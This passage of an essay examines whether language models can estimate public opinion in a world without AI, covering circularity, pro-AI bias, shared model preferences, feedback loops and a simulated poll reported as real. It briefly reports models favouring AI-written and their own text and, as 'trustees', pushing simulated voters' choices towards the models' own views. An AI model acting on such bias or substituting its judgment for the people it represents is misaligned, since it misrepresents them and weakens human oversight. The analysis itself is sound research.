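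This test works well for Y0 if the researcher asks a model directly for percentages. The researcher could ask what share of all adults would agree in the no-AI world, and then ask separately for the shares of men and women. If the overall share doesn't fall between the other two, no possible society could match all three answers. Passing the test proves little, though, because a model that answers 50% to every question would also pass.

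Neumann and colleagues therefore added a test based on what experts already expect. Men and women should give similar ratings of how harmful it is to claim that a circle is round, but different ratings for claims about abortion. None of the nine models matched both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap between men's and women's ratings even on the trivial claims, while GPT-4 produced almost no gap on either kind.

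A similar test for the no-AI world would use questions that AI should not have affected, such as whether people prefer summer to winter. If the simulated share who prefer summer changes by 6 points when the researcher removes AI, the method is changing something else as well. The test assumes that the researcher knows which opinions AI has not affected. It also needs questions on which AI clearly did change people's minds, because otherwise a simulator that always gives the same answer for both worlds would pass. These could include questions about AI itself, which people in the no-AI world would have had much less reason to think about. For the questions in between, such as whether getting help with an essay is cheating, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

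## Is it viciously circular to ask AI what people would think without AI?

Some of the checks above use one AI model to test another, and the method as a whole uses AI to find out how AI has changed people. That sounds like reasoning in a circle. Written out as an argument, the charge is:

1. To judge how far AI has changed public opinion, a developer needs an estimate of Y0, the share who would agree in the no-AI world.
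2. The estimate comes from an AI model, and AI's influence on people has shaped that model.
3. A judgement that depends on the thing it judges is no independent check on that thing.
4. So the estimate is no independent check on AI's influence.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. Trials in which people give up AI, and surveys that interviewed the same people before and after late 2022, also provide evidence about AI's influence, though they miss much of it. Premise 2 is true of the commercial models that most researchers use, but "AI" has two meanings in it. The estimator is AI because it is a language model, while the influence in question is chatbots' effect on public opinion since late 2022. A language model trained only on text from before then would still be AI, but it could not have been affected by that influence.

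Premise 3 is the weakest because it is false as a general rule. A doctor who thinks she has the flu can test herself. Her judgement may depend on the thing she is judging, since flu can affect concentration, but the test should still come out negative if she is healthy. A thermometer is useful only because its reading depends on the temperature. Dependence is a problem when it makes the result the same whatever the truth is. For Y0, the question is whether the estimate would have been different if opinion in the no-AI world had been different.

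### A gauge that confirms itself

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can show that a source of belief is reliable without relying on that source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its current name. His main example was sense perception. The obvious way to show that our senses are reliable is to collect many beliefs based on them and count how many are true. But to check whether there was a cup on the table, one has to look again or reach for it, which uses the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes this from an ordinary circular argument, in which the conclusion is also a premise. Here no premise states that the senses are reliable, but anyone who accepts the premises already assumes that they are.

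Alston concluded that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, provided the senses are in fact reliable. He wasn't happy with this, because believers in crystal balls could argue the same way, by looking into the ball to see whether its earlier predictions had come true. The argument therefore can't be used to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and Alston compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread". *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting such arguments has even worse consequences than he thought.

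In 2000, Jonathan Vogel illustrated what he calls bootstrapping with a driver named Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she doesn't know that it is. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Every step uses a reliable process, yet she seems to have learned nothing about the gauge, because she never looked into the tank. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", her notes would still have shown a match every time.

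Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that a theory makes knowledge about reliability too easy to get if it lets people gain knowledge from a source without knowing that the source is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, requiring them to know this is not enough to stop Roxanne, because she could learn that the gauge is reliable at the same moment as she gains knowledge from it. The rule has to be stricter, so that she must know the gauge is reliable first. But this stricter rule leads to scepticism, because knowing that a source is reliable requires knowing that some of its results are true, and finding that out takes another source that one already knows is reliable.

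The stricter rule would forbid using any simulator to study the no-AI world until somebody had shown that it was right about that world, which nobody can do. It would also forbid extending a trend from old polls, or estimating what would have happened if a war had ended differently. Few people would accept that, so a milder rule is needed. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) oppose rejecting this type of reasoning altogether and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to answer the objection.

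The philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Roxanne fails this condition because she would have believed her gauge worked even if it were broken. Philosophers dispute whether all knowledge must meet this "sensitivity" condition, partly because some ordinary conclusions from experience don't. But it is hard to find a better condition for testing an instrument.

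Alvin Goldman's discussion of eyesight helps show which faults such a test can detect. We would notice if our eyes made random errors, because they would give us masses of contradictory beliefs, but we might never notice if the errors were consistent. Similarly, a simulator that made random errors about the no-AI world would give contradictory answers when a researcher asked the same question in different ways, but one that always leaned four points towards chatbots' opinions could be perfectly consistent.

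Strictly speaking, asking a model for Y0 is not epistemically circular, because the question is about people, not the model's reliability. It becomes circular when a researcher uses that model, or others like it, to show that the answer is right. Alston could excuse this kind of circularity for the senses because we have nothing else to check them with. Researchers testing a language model can check it against old surveys and living people, so they have much less excuse.

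### How thermometers improved without a standard

Science has escaped from similar circles before. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes one in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Early thermometers measured temperature by how far a liquid expanded. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, one needs to know the temperature, and that takes a thermometer that somebody has already checked. Instrument makers could mark 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water and divide the distance between the marks into equal parts, but different liquids then disagreed everywhere in between. The lecture slides in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce these readings from the book:

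| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody knew the true temperatures, so the instruments couldn't be checked against them. The slides list several possible reactions, including picking one instrument and calling it the standard. A developer could do the same with a simulator and define Y0 as whatever it produces. That would settle the disagreements between simulators, but the figure would no longer measure AI's effect on people.

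Chang explains how measurement improved through "epistemic iteration", which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it. People could tell hot from cold by touch well enough to build crude instruments. The instruments then corrected the sense of touch. For example, they showed that a deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year, even though it feels warm in winter and cool in summer. Ordinary thermometers break at the temperatures inside a pottery kiln. According to *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay about Chang's book, the way to extend measurement to such places is to try several different methods and believe the ones that agree.

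A faulty instrument can help build a better one, even when there is no standard to check either against, and this answers part of the circularity charge. Liu's work on Classical Chinese is a small example. It used a present-day language model to re-date the books for a model that was supposed to contain nothing written after 1840. A researcher could likewise use a 2026 model to find AI-written pages or wrongly dated articles, then train a new simulator without them.

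But a kiln heats every instrument put into it, so the next measurement may expose a bad method. The no-AI world can't affect any instrument, and repeating the process adds no new information about it. Kiln measurements can also rely on different physical effects, whereas language models tend to share their errors. Agreement between methods helps researchers improve their instruments, but it doesn't prove that the instruments are right. Chang himself recommends coherence between methods "as a philosophy of progress, rather than justification", in a passage quoted in NYU slides on a later chapter.

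The readings in the table are also a reason to be cautious about testing a simulator on publics researchers can survey. All three thermometers agree at both fixed points, but halfway up the mercury scale the water thermometer reads 24 degrees lower. The fixed points for a simulator are the public of late 2022 and the public of today. Matching both would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the simulator is right about a society that developed differently from late 2022 on.

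### How climate researchers remove human emissions

Climate attribution resembles the estimation of Y0 more closely. To estimate how much of the observed warming people have caused, researchers need to know how warm the planet would be without human emissions, which nobody can measure directly. They run a climate model with all the known influences and test it against the observed climate, then run it again without the emissions. The difference between the two runs is the estimated human effect, just as Y1 − Y0 is AI's effect. The researchers live in the warmed world and use its weather records to develop and test their models, but that alone doesn't make their estimate circular.

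Much of a climate model comes from physics that doesn't depend on the climate record. Scientists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and energy is conserved with or without human emissions. Different causes of warming also leave different traces. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, while a brighter sun would warm both. If the sun had been responsible, the observations would have fitted the models' greenhouse pattern badly, so the result depends on what actually caused the warming.

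Carbon emissions don't change the equations in a climate model. A simulated public has no comparable basis, because nobody knows laws of opinion that hold equally with and without chatbots. A language model learns its rules for answering from people's writing, so AI can influence both those rules and the data used to test them.

AI also has no known fingerprint in public opinion. A change that started after late 2022, moved towards the answers chatbots give and was largest among heavy users would suggest AI's influence, but heavy users differ from other people in many ways. The climate comparison shows that reasoning from an observed world to an unobserved one need not be circular, but it gives no reason to trust a simulator that lacks what makes the climate models trustworthy.

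### When two histories produce the same text

AI can influence an estimate through the text that the model learned from. Imagine two histories that lead to the same present. In one, chatbots raised agreement with some statement from 50% to 58%. In the other, agreement would have risen to 58% anyway. Y0 is 50% in the first history and 58% in the second, but suppose that people write exactly the same things in 2026 in both. A model that learned only from the text of 2026 would be identical in both histories and give the same estimate, so it would be wrong in at least one of them. Better prompts can't solve this, because the model contains no information about which history happened.

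Real training data also include older text, which may show whether agreement was already rising before ChatGPT came out. If it does, we can use it to tell the two histories apart. A time-bounded model is trained only on this older text, which removes this dependence if the dates are right. The estimate may still be wrong, but not because of AI's influence.

Software that selects text can make the dependence worse. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews research on search systems that match queries to documents by meaning. Dai and colleagues found that such systems tend to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones that say the same thing, and later researchers reported a similar bias toward AI-generated images and videos. One proposed explanation is that the systems score text as more relevant when a language model can easily predict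 it. If a simulated person uses such a system to look up the news before answering, AI-written articles will influence the answer more than their share of the web would suggest.

### Models that favour AI

Post-training can also introduce circularity. An assistant trained to answer a moral question in a certain way may give much the same answer whatever people in a world without AI would think. The danger is greatest on questions about technology if models are biased in favour of AI, and there is some evidence that they are.

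In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) first asked 11 post-trained models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually in first place. This may be good advice, and the researchers don't count it as bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

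Their salary test is more convincing because the models' estimates can be checked against real salaries. They took about 1,000 AI jobs from US government records and matched them with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and those of the other jobs by 3.5%. For 495 pairs, the researchers swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many students complete AI programmes, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both tests.

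High salary estimates aren't opinions about values, so a survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues, which Trabelsi and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

A bias like this may not cancel out when a researcher simulates both worlds and subtracts one result from the other. Suppose that half of adults would trust medical software with a diagnosis whether or not generative AI existed, and that a model overestimates that share by 6 points whenever the prompt mentions AI. The model then gives 56% for today's world, where the prompt mentions AI, and 50% for the no-AI world, where it doesn't. AI appears to have raised trust by 6 points when it had no effect.

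Using a base model removes the effect of the developer's post-training from the estimate, but it might not remove the preference for AI. Trabelsi and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so the preference could come from enthusiasm for AI in recent text, which base models also learn from. A time-bounded base model would avoid the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT. It would still reflect how people felt about AI in 2022, and it should, because the no-AI world shares our history up to then.

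### Checking one model with another

A researcher may also use AI to judge how good the simulation is, such as by having a second model rate how believable the simulated people are. This is the closest parallel to Roxanne and her gauge. If both models have learned the same false things about the public, the second will rate the first one's mistakes as believable.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that models share preferences. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had each of five language models describe the same items. The same models then chose between a human and an AI description, seeing each pair in both orders. Because the AI descriptions might have been better, human research assistants also made some of the same choices, without knowing who wrote each description. For products, the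 models chose AI-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than the research assistants did.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model preferred its own writing. If y is the share of choices in which model j prefers text by model i to human text, his equation is

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + e,

where μ is a constant, aᵢ is how attractive model i's text is to every model, bⱼ is how strongly model j prefers AI-written text in general, and e is what remains unexplained. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for one's own writing. Across all three kinds of text it was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with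 36% for people.

Żatuchin found a larger preference, about 15 points, in data from an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question also repeats what that model already believes, so Żatuchin can't tell whether the models preferred their own wording or passages that agreed with them. Agreement is the bigger worry when a model checks a simulated public, because a model that believes most farmers oppose a policy will find simulated farmers who oppose it realistic.

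In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) investigated whether models prefer job applications that resemble their own output. Hiring models may favour résumés written by the same model over those written by people or by competing models, according to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a report from TRAILS, the research institute where Xu works.

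If models favoured only their own output, a researcher could have another company's model do the checking. But this would not correct for a preference that all models share, or for a shared mistake about the public. The evidence for a shared preference comes from five models that are now old, and Żatuchin also works for a company, Rankfor.AI. Still, the evidence fits the earlier finding that models answer surveys similarly.

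Asking people in 2026 whether the simulated answers sound right only partly solves the circularity problem. They have to imagine a world without AI, and years of living with it may have changed what seems plausible to them. Researchers can avoid this influence by checking the simulator against surveys from before ChatGPT, because later AI could not have affected those answers.

The charge of circularity would not apply to a time-bounded base model that a researcher tests only on such surveys, because premise 2 would be false. AI's effects on the public could then influence the estimate only through the researcher's choices, such as which questions to ask. The estimate could still be off by 10 points with no way to check it, but that is a different fault from circularity. Prompting a 2026 assistant to forget AI and then asking another assistant whether it succeeded involves all three dependences.

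### When the estimate changes the people

The estimate can also change what people think if a developer trains a chatbot on it, which creates a longer loop. Millions of people talk to the chatbot and adopt some of its views, their words become training data for the next simulator, and that simulator produces the next estimate. An error in the first estimate can then reappear in the next one a few years later and look like evidence that the first was right.

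*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop of this kind between people and an AI system. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person receives a new, imprecise observation of the number and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines everybody's beliefs and sends back the result, which each person combines with their own observations. The people mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent information, although it already contains what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report a more confident belief to the AI, and count the same evidence again when it comes back.

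The outcome depends on λ₁, the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂, the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's beliefs approach the true number. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a false one. This product is the factor by which recycled evidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the product is 1.1, the recycled evidence grows by 10% each time, while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the recycled evidence eventually outweighs them. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Larger groups don't necessarily exceed 1, because trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows.

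Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 characters and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The characters debated four topics from an internet forum, including whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. In each round the authority read everyone's opinion and sent out a summary, and the characters revised their views. On every topic, their views converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because one model played every part and because Chuang and colleagues found that simulated groups drift towards agreement even without an authority.

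Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models for a year. If the loop narrows people's ideas, users should mention a smaller variety of concepts over time, and the decline should speed up after each new model version. For moral, political and religious concepts, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed declines, but only two were statistically significant. They describe this as early evidence and admit that something else may have changed at the same time.

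Qiu and colleagues criticise current alignment methods for treating human feedback as though the model had not influenced it. An estimate of Y0 is supposed to correct this mistake. But if the simulator learns from people whom earlier chatbots influenced, the estimate becomes part of the same feedback loop between models and people.

### How fast errors build up

A toy model, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on outside data. Let eₜ be the error in the estimate after round t, in percentage points. In each round, human data free of AI's influence remove a fraction w of the existing error, and the simulator adds a bias of d points, always in the same direction:

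eₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)eₜ + d.

The error stops growing when the amount removed equals the amount added, which happens at d/w. Starting from zero error, with d = 2 points:

| Share of error removed each round (w) | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 | No limit |

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so "no limit" means the error grows until the estimate reaches 0 or 100. The rows for w = 0.1 and w = 0 are less than a point apart after three rounds, so a developer could easily think a process will settle when it never will.

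The circle is vicious when w = 0, meaning that every piece of evidence that could reveal an error in the estimate already contains that error. Roxanne is in this position because her only evidence about her gauge is its own readings. When w = 0.1, the circle isn't vicious in this sense because outside evidence limits the error, but an estimate that is off by 20 points is still useless for detecting an 8-point effect.

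A developer can avoid the build-up by training every new simulator from scratch on the same archive of text and surveys from before late 2022, so that nothing carries over from one round to the next. In the toy model, this is w = 1, and the error stays at 2 points.

However, the archive becomes outdated as the no-AI world changes. If the bias grew in proportion to the time since 2022, a bias of 2 points after four years would become 7 points after fourteen. By then a developer might do better with newer data that removed only half of the error each round, since the error would be 4 points instead of 7. But someone would have to keep collecting answers from people whom AI had barely influenced, and there are fewer of them each year.

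## What authority could simulated answers have over real people?

Suppose a developer had an accurate estimate of Y0. In an invented example, 42% of adults today say that a student who hands in an essay that somebody else helped write has cheated, and 54% would have said so in the no-AI world. A student now asks a chatbot to rewrite a weak paragraph. The chatbot should probably just do it if the developer goes by today's public, but should perhaps warn the student first if the developer goes by the no-AI public. Even with this estimate, the developer still needs a reason to follow what people would have thought rather than what they think now.

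### A warning, a piece of evidence or a target

The figure's most modest use is as a warning. A 12-point gap is a reason to check what chatbots have been telling students about essays, and to stop counting users' approval of those answers as independent evidence that the answers are good. Using the figure this way overrules nobody, and a false alarm wastes only some staff time.

The developer could also give the figure to real people who are deciding the matter. Members of a citizens' assembly on AI in schools could hear both percentages and how uncertain the simulated one is. They might conclude that chatbots had talked the public into something, or that people had sensibly changed their minds once everyone could get the same help. They may trust an exact-looking percentage more than they should, so they would also need to hear from critics of the method.

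The most ambitious use is as a binding target, where the developer trains the chatbot to match the no-AI public whatever living people say.

Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, has studied the similar question of when political parties may use simulated focus groups. According to *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), his team's answer depends on how risky and reversible the decision is and how closely the simulated voters match real ones. Novelli sees little risk in internal brainstorming but would not let a party use simulated voters to decide whether to enter an alliance. A warning is close to brainstorming, but a binding target is more like the alliance decision, because people who have adopted a chatbot's views won't all drop them when the developer retrains it. Nobody can measure how closely simulated people match the public in a world without AI, because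 that public doesn't exist.

### What a simulated public can't replace

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (previously titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*), Lazar and Manuali (2024) give a deeper reason against a binding target. They argue that parts of democracy have worth beyond the decisions it produces. Democracy treats citizens as equals, lets them authorise those in power and hold them to account, and lets them take part in political life. It also has practical benefits: losers have a reason to accept defeat, opponents can change one another's minds, and a group can pool what its members know.

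Lazar and Manuali then consider having language models represent individual voters, and they see problems even if the models predict those voters well. People wouldn't develop civic virtues by leaving politics to a model, and those on the losing side would have little reason to accept the result. When real opponents debate, they sometimes come to see a question from each other's point of view and make concessions, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself. Citizens wouldn't have that experience if models debated for them. The models' debate would probably also miss facts that come out only because people fight for their interests, as well as new proposals.

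These objections are stronger for the no-AI world. Ann can complain if a model represents her badly, but her counterpart in the no-AI world can't, and never authorised anyone to speak for her. A binding target also gives living people's opinions no weight where they differ from those of the no-AI public. For example, if a student asked why the chatbot had warned them about cheating, the answer would be that most people in an imaginary society would have wanted it to.

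Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when somebody decides how chatbots should talk, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public shape chatbots. The staff who make these decisions now are unelected, so a company that followed Y0 instead of its staff's opinions would not take anything away from voters. But the company could also ask living people, and following Y0 means ignoring their answer.

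### Delegates and trustees

Representatives already act on guesses about what people would want, so perhaps an AI system may too. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who does what voters ask, from a trustee, who does what he or she judges best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". If a politician may sometimes go against a current majority, it isn't obvious why an AI system should never do so.

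Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how models behave in each role. They had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, vote on American policies for 100 invented people. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short term (S) and the long term (L). In one version, the researchers combined the two scores as

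U = αS + (1 − α)L,

and counted whichever vote had the higher U. For example, suppose that "yes" to a limit on carbon emissions scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. With α = 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 40. With α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to the long term, "yes" wins by 70 to 52.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the prompt. On policies that experts disagree about, such as immigration and the minimum wage, this is how often the votes matched that view:

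| Simulated voters | Delegate | Trustee, mostly long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When the models judged what was good for Republicans and poorer people, they mostly moved those people's votes towards the models' own opinions. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

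On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccines and climate change, the trustee votes were closer to the experts' position. Among Republicans, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the models' default positions already matched the experts' on these subjects, so the votes might have shifted for the same reason as on immigration. GPT-4o also wrote the voters' biographies, so there are no real voters to ask whether the trustee served them well.

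A developer who treats Y0 as binding is not acting as a delegate, because living people have asked for something else. The developer is also not the kind of representative Burke described. Burke claimed to have thought harder about the public good than his voters had, but people in the no-AI world are no wiser than we are. His voters in Bristol could also remove him at the next election.

A closer parallel is a doctor who asks an unconscious patient's family what the patient would have wanted. The family's guess counts because the patient can't speak, and it stops counting when the patient wakes up and disagrees. Simulated answers lack this justification because the living public can speak for itself.

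### Changes of mind that people welcome

People may also be glad that AI changed their minds. Lazar and Manuali mention promising results from chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory this way would probably call the change an improvement, but a developer with a binding target would train the chatbot towards a public in which more people still believed the theory.

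One reply is that their approval may come from the same influence. If a chatbot persuades someone that help with essays is harmless, that person will probably think the conversation did them good, because they judge it by their new views. Similarly, an old man may sincerely insist on leaving everything to his carer, but a court can still reject the will if the carer put improper pressure on him.

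But the court needs evidence about what the carer did, not just evidence that he would have written a different will if he had never met her. Similarly, a gap between Y1 and Y0 shows only that opinion would have been different. The developer still has to find out how it changed, including whether chatbots gave people true information and whether people also heard the other side.

People in a world without AI would still be influenced by television, advertising and social media. Treating their simulated opinions as a binding target would favour those influences over AI merely because they came first. AI deserves closer attention because developers train it on opinions it may have changed. This justifies a warning, but not overruling people who have thought about the change in their opinions and accept it.

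### A simulation that passed for a poll

Whoever produces an estimate of Y0 may also want a particular result. The Aaru simulation that Axios cited in March 2026 shows how easily such a figure can gain authority. Aaru made it for Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit that campaigns on maternal health. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) opens with the finding that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and reports support of more than 75% for federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage and paid maternity leave. It also says that nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. It explains only at the end that the respondents are simulated.

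Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), the story with the figure on doctors and nurses, at first presented Aaru's results as the views of American adults, according to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*. It now carries a note that Aaru is a simulation firm. Heartland Forward's document puts trust at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. An error of 3 points could turn either majority into a minority, and the average error Pew found for its digital twins was four times that size.

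The other figures spread despite the correction. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), a local story from 31 March, attributes the 88% to the nonprofit without mentioning a simulation. In a press release, Heartland Forward presented the results as proof that "Americans in every region of the country support the need to act".

50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, refuses to include simulated ones. It argues that a poll is a way of talking to people, and that if simulations learn from polls and polls include simulations, actual public opinion could get lost. Simulated figures mislabelled as polls can also affect policy. The political scientist James Bisbee told Mother Jones that politicians rely on polls to understand the public mood and adjust what they do.

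### How much the settings matter

Heartland Forward's document doesn't say which model, prompt or settings Aaru used, and such choices can determine the result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured their effect. In the study, 85 real people had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, combining nine models at different temperatures or amounts of reasoning with three levels of detail about each person and three ways of presenting the questions.

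Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a link in either direction or no link. With one set of choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, almost exactly right, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Part of the problem is the small sample. When Cummins split the real people into two halves, the correlation in one half was typically about as far from the other half's correlation as the simulated figures were. But the simulated figures depend on settings that a researcher can choose, while differences between samples of people are due to chance.

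Cummins also used 500 of Argyle and colleagues' respondents to repeat their comparison of how strongly pairs of answers are related, this time with 66 versions of the simulation. The pattern in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the real one. Among the 53 versions that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. No settings did best on every measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full details and a temperature of 1.5 did best on this comparison, but it did worse than roughly three quarters of the alternatives on the correlation between the two questionnaires.

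A developer with a stake in Y0 could take advantage of this. Suppose that 100 defensible set-ups give estimates scattered at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest will typically be about 65% and the lowest about 35%. If 58% of people agree today, the developer could report either that AI had lowered agreement by 7 points or that it had raised it by 23, and in both cases describe the chosen method truthfully.

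Ordinary pollsters have some of this freedom too. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, points out that falling response rates have pushed nearly all of them towards heavier statistical modelling, and that Pew weights its panel by a dozen variables. But they are adjusting answers that real people gave, and elections sometimes show which pollsters were wrong.

Cummins recommends that researchers register in advance what a simulation is for, which human data they will test it against and how they will measure success. They should also run every reasonable set-up and publish the full range of results. To choose one set-up, they should use part of the human data and test it on the rest. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the error in the correlation was 0.003 in the first half and 0.38 in the second. With the 500 respondents, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, so the method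 may need a large human sample. For Y0, that sample would have to come from surveys conducted before late 2022.

Registration doesn't help much if the developer has already tried the set-ups in private. It would be safer for outsiders to write the plan, including the wording of the questions and what action each size of gap would justify, before anyone runs the simulation. The developer should then publish the profiles, prompts and code, and use a model that anyone can download, so that a team with no stake in the answer can repeat the work and try its own settings. If results differ across reasonable settings on whether AI raised or lowered agreement, the developer should report that the simulation was inconclusive.

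These precautions make it harder to pick a convenient result, but they don't reveal an error that every set-up shares, such as a bias in favour of AI.
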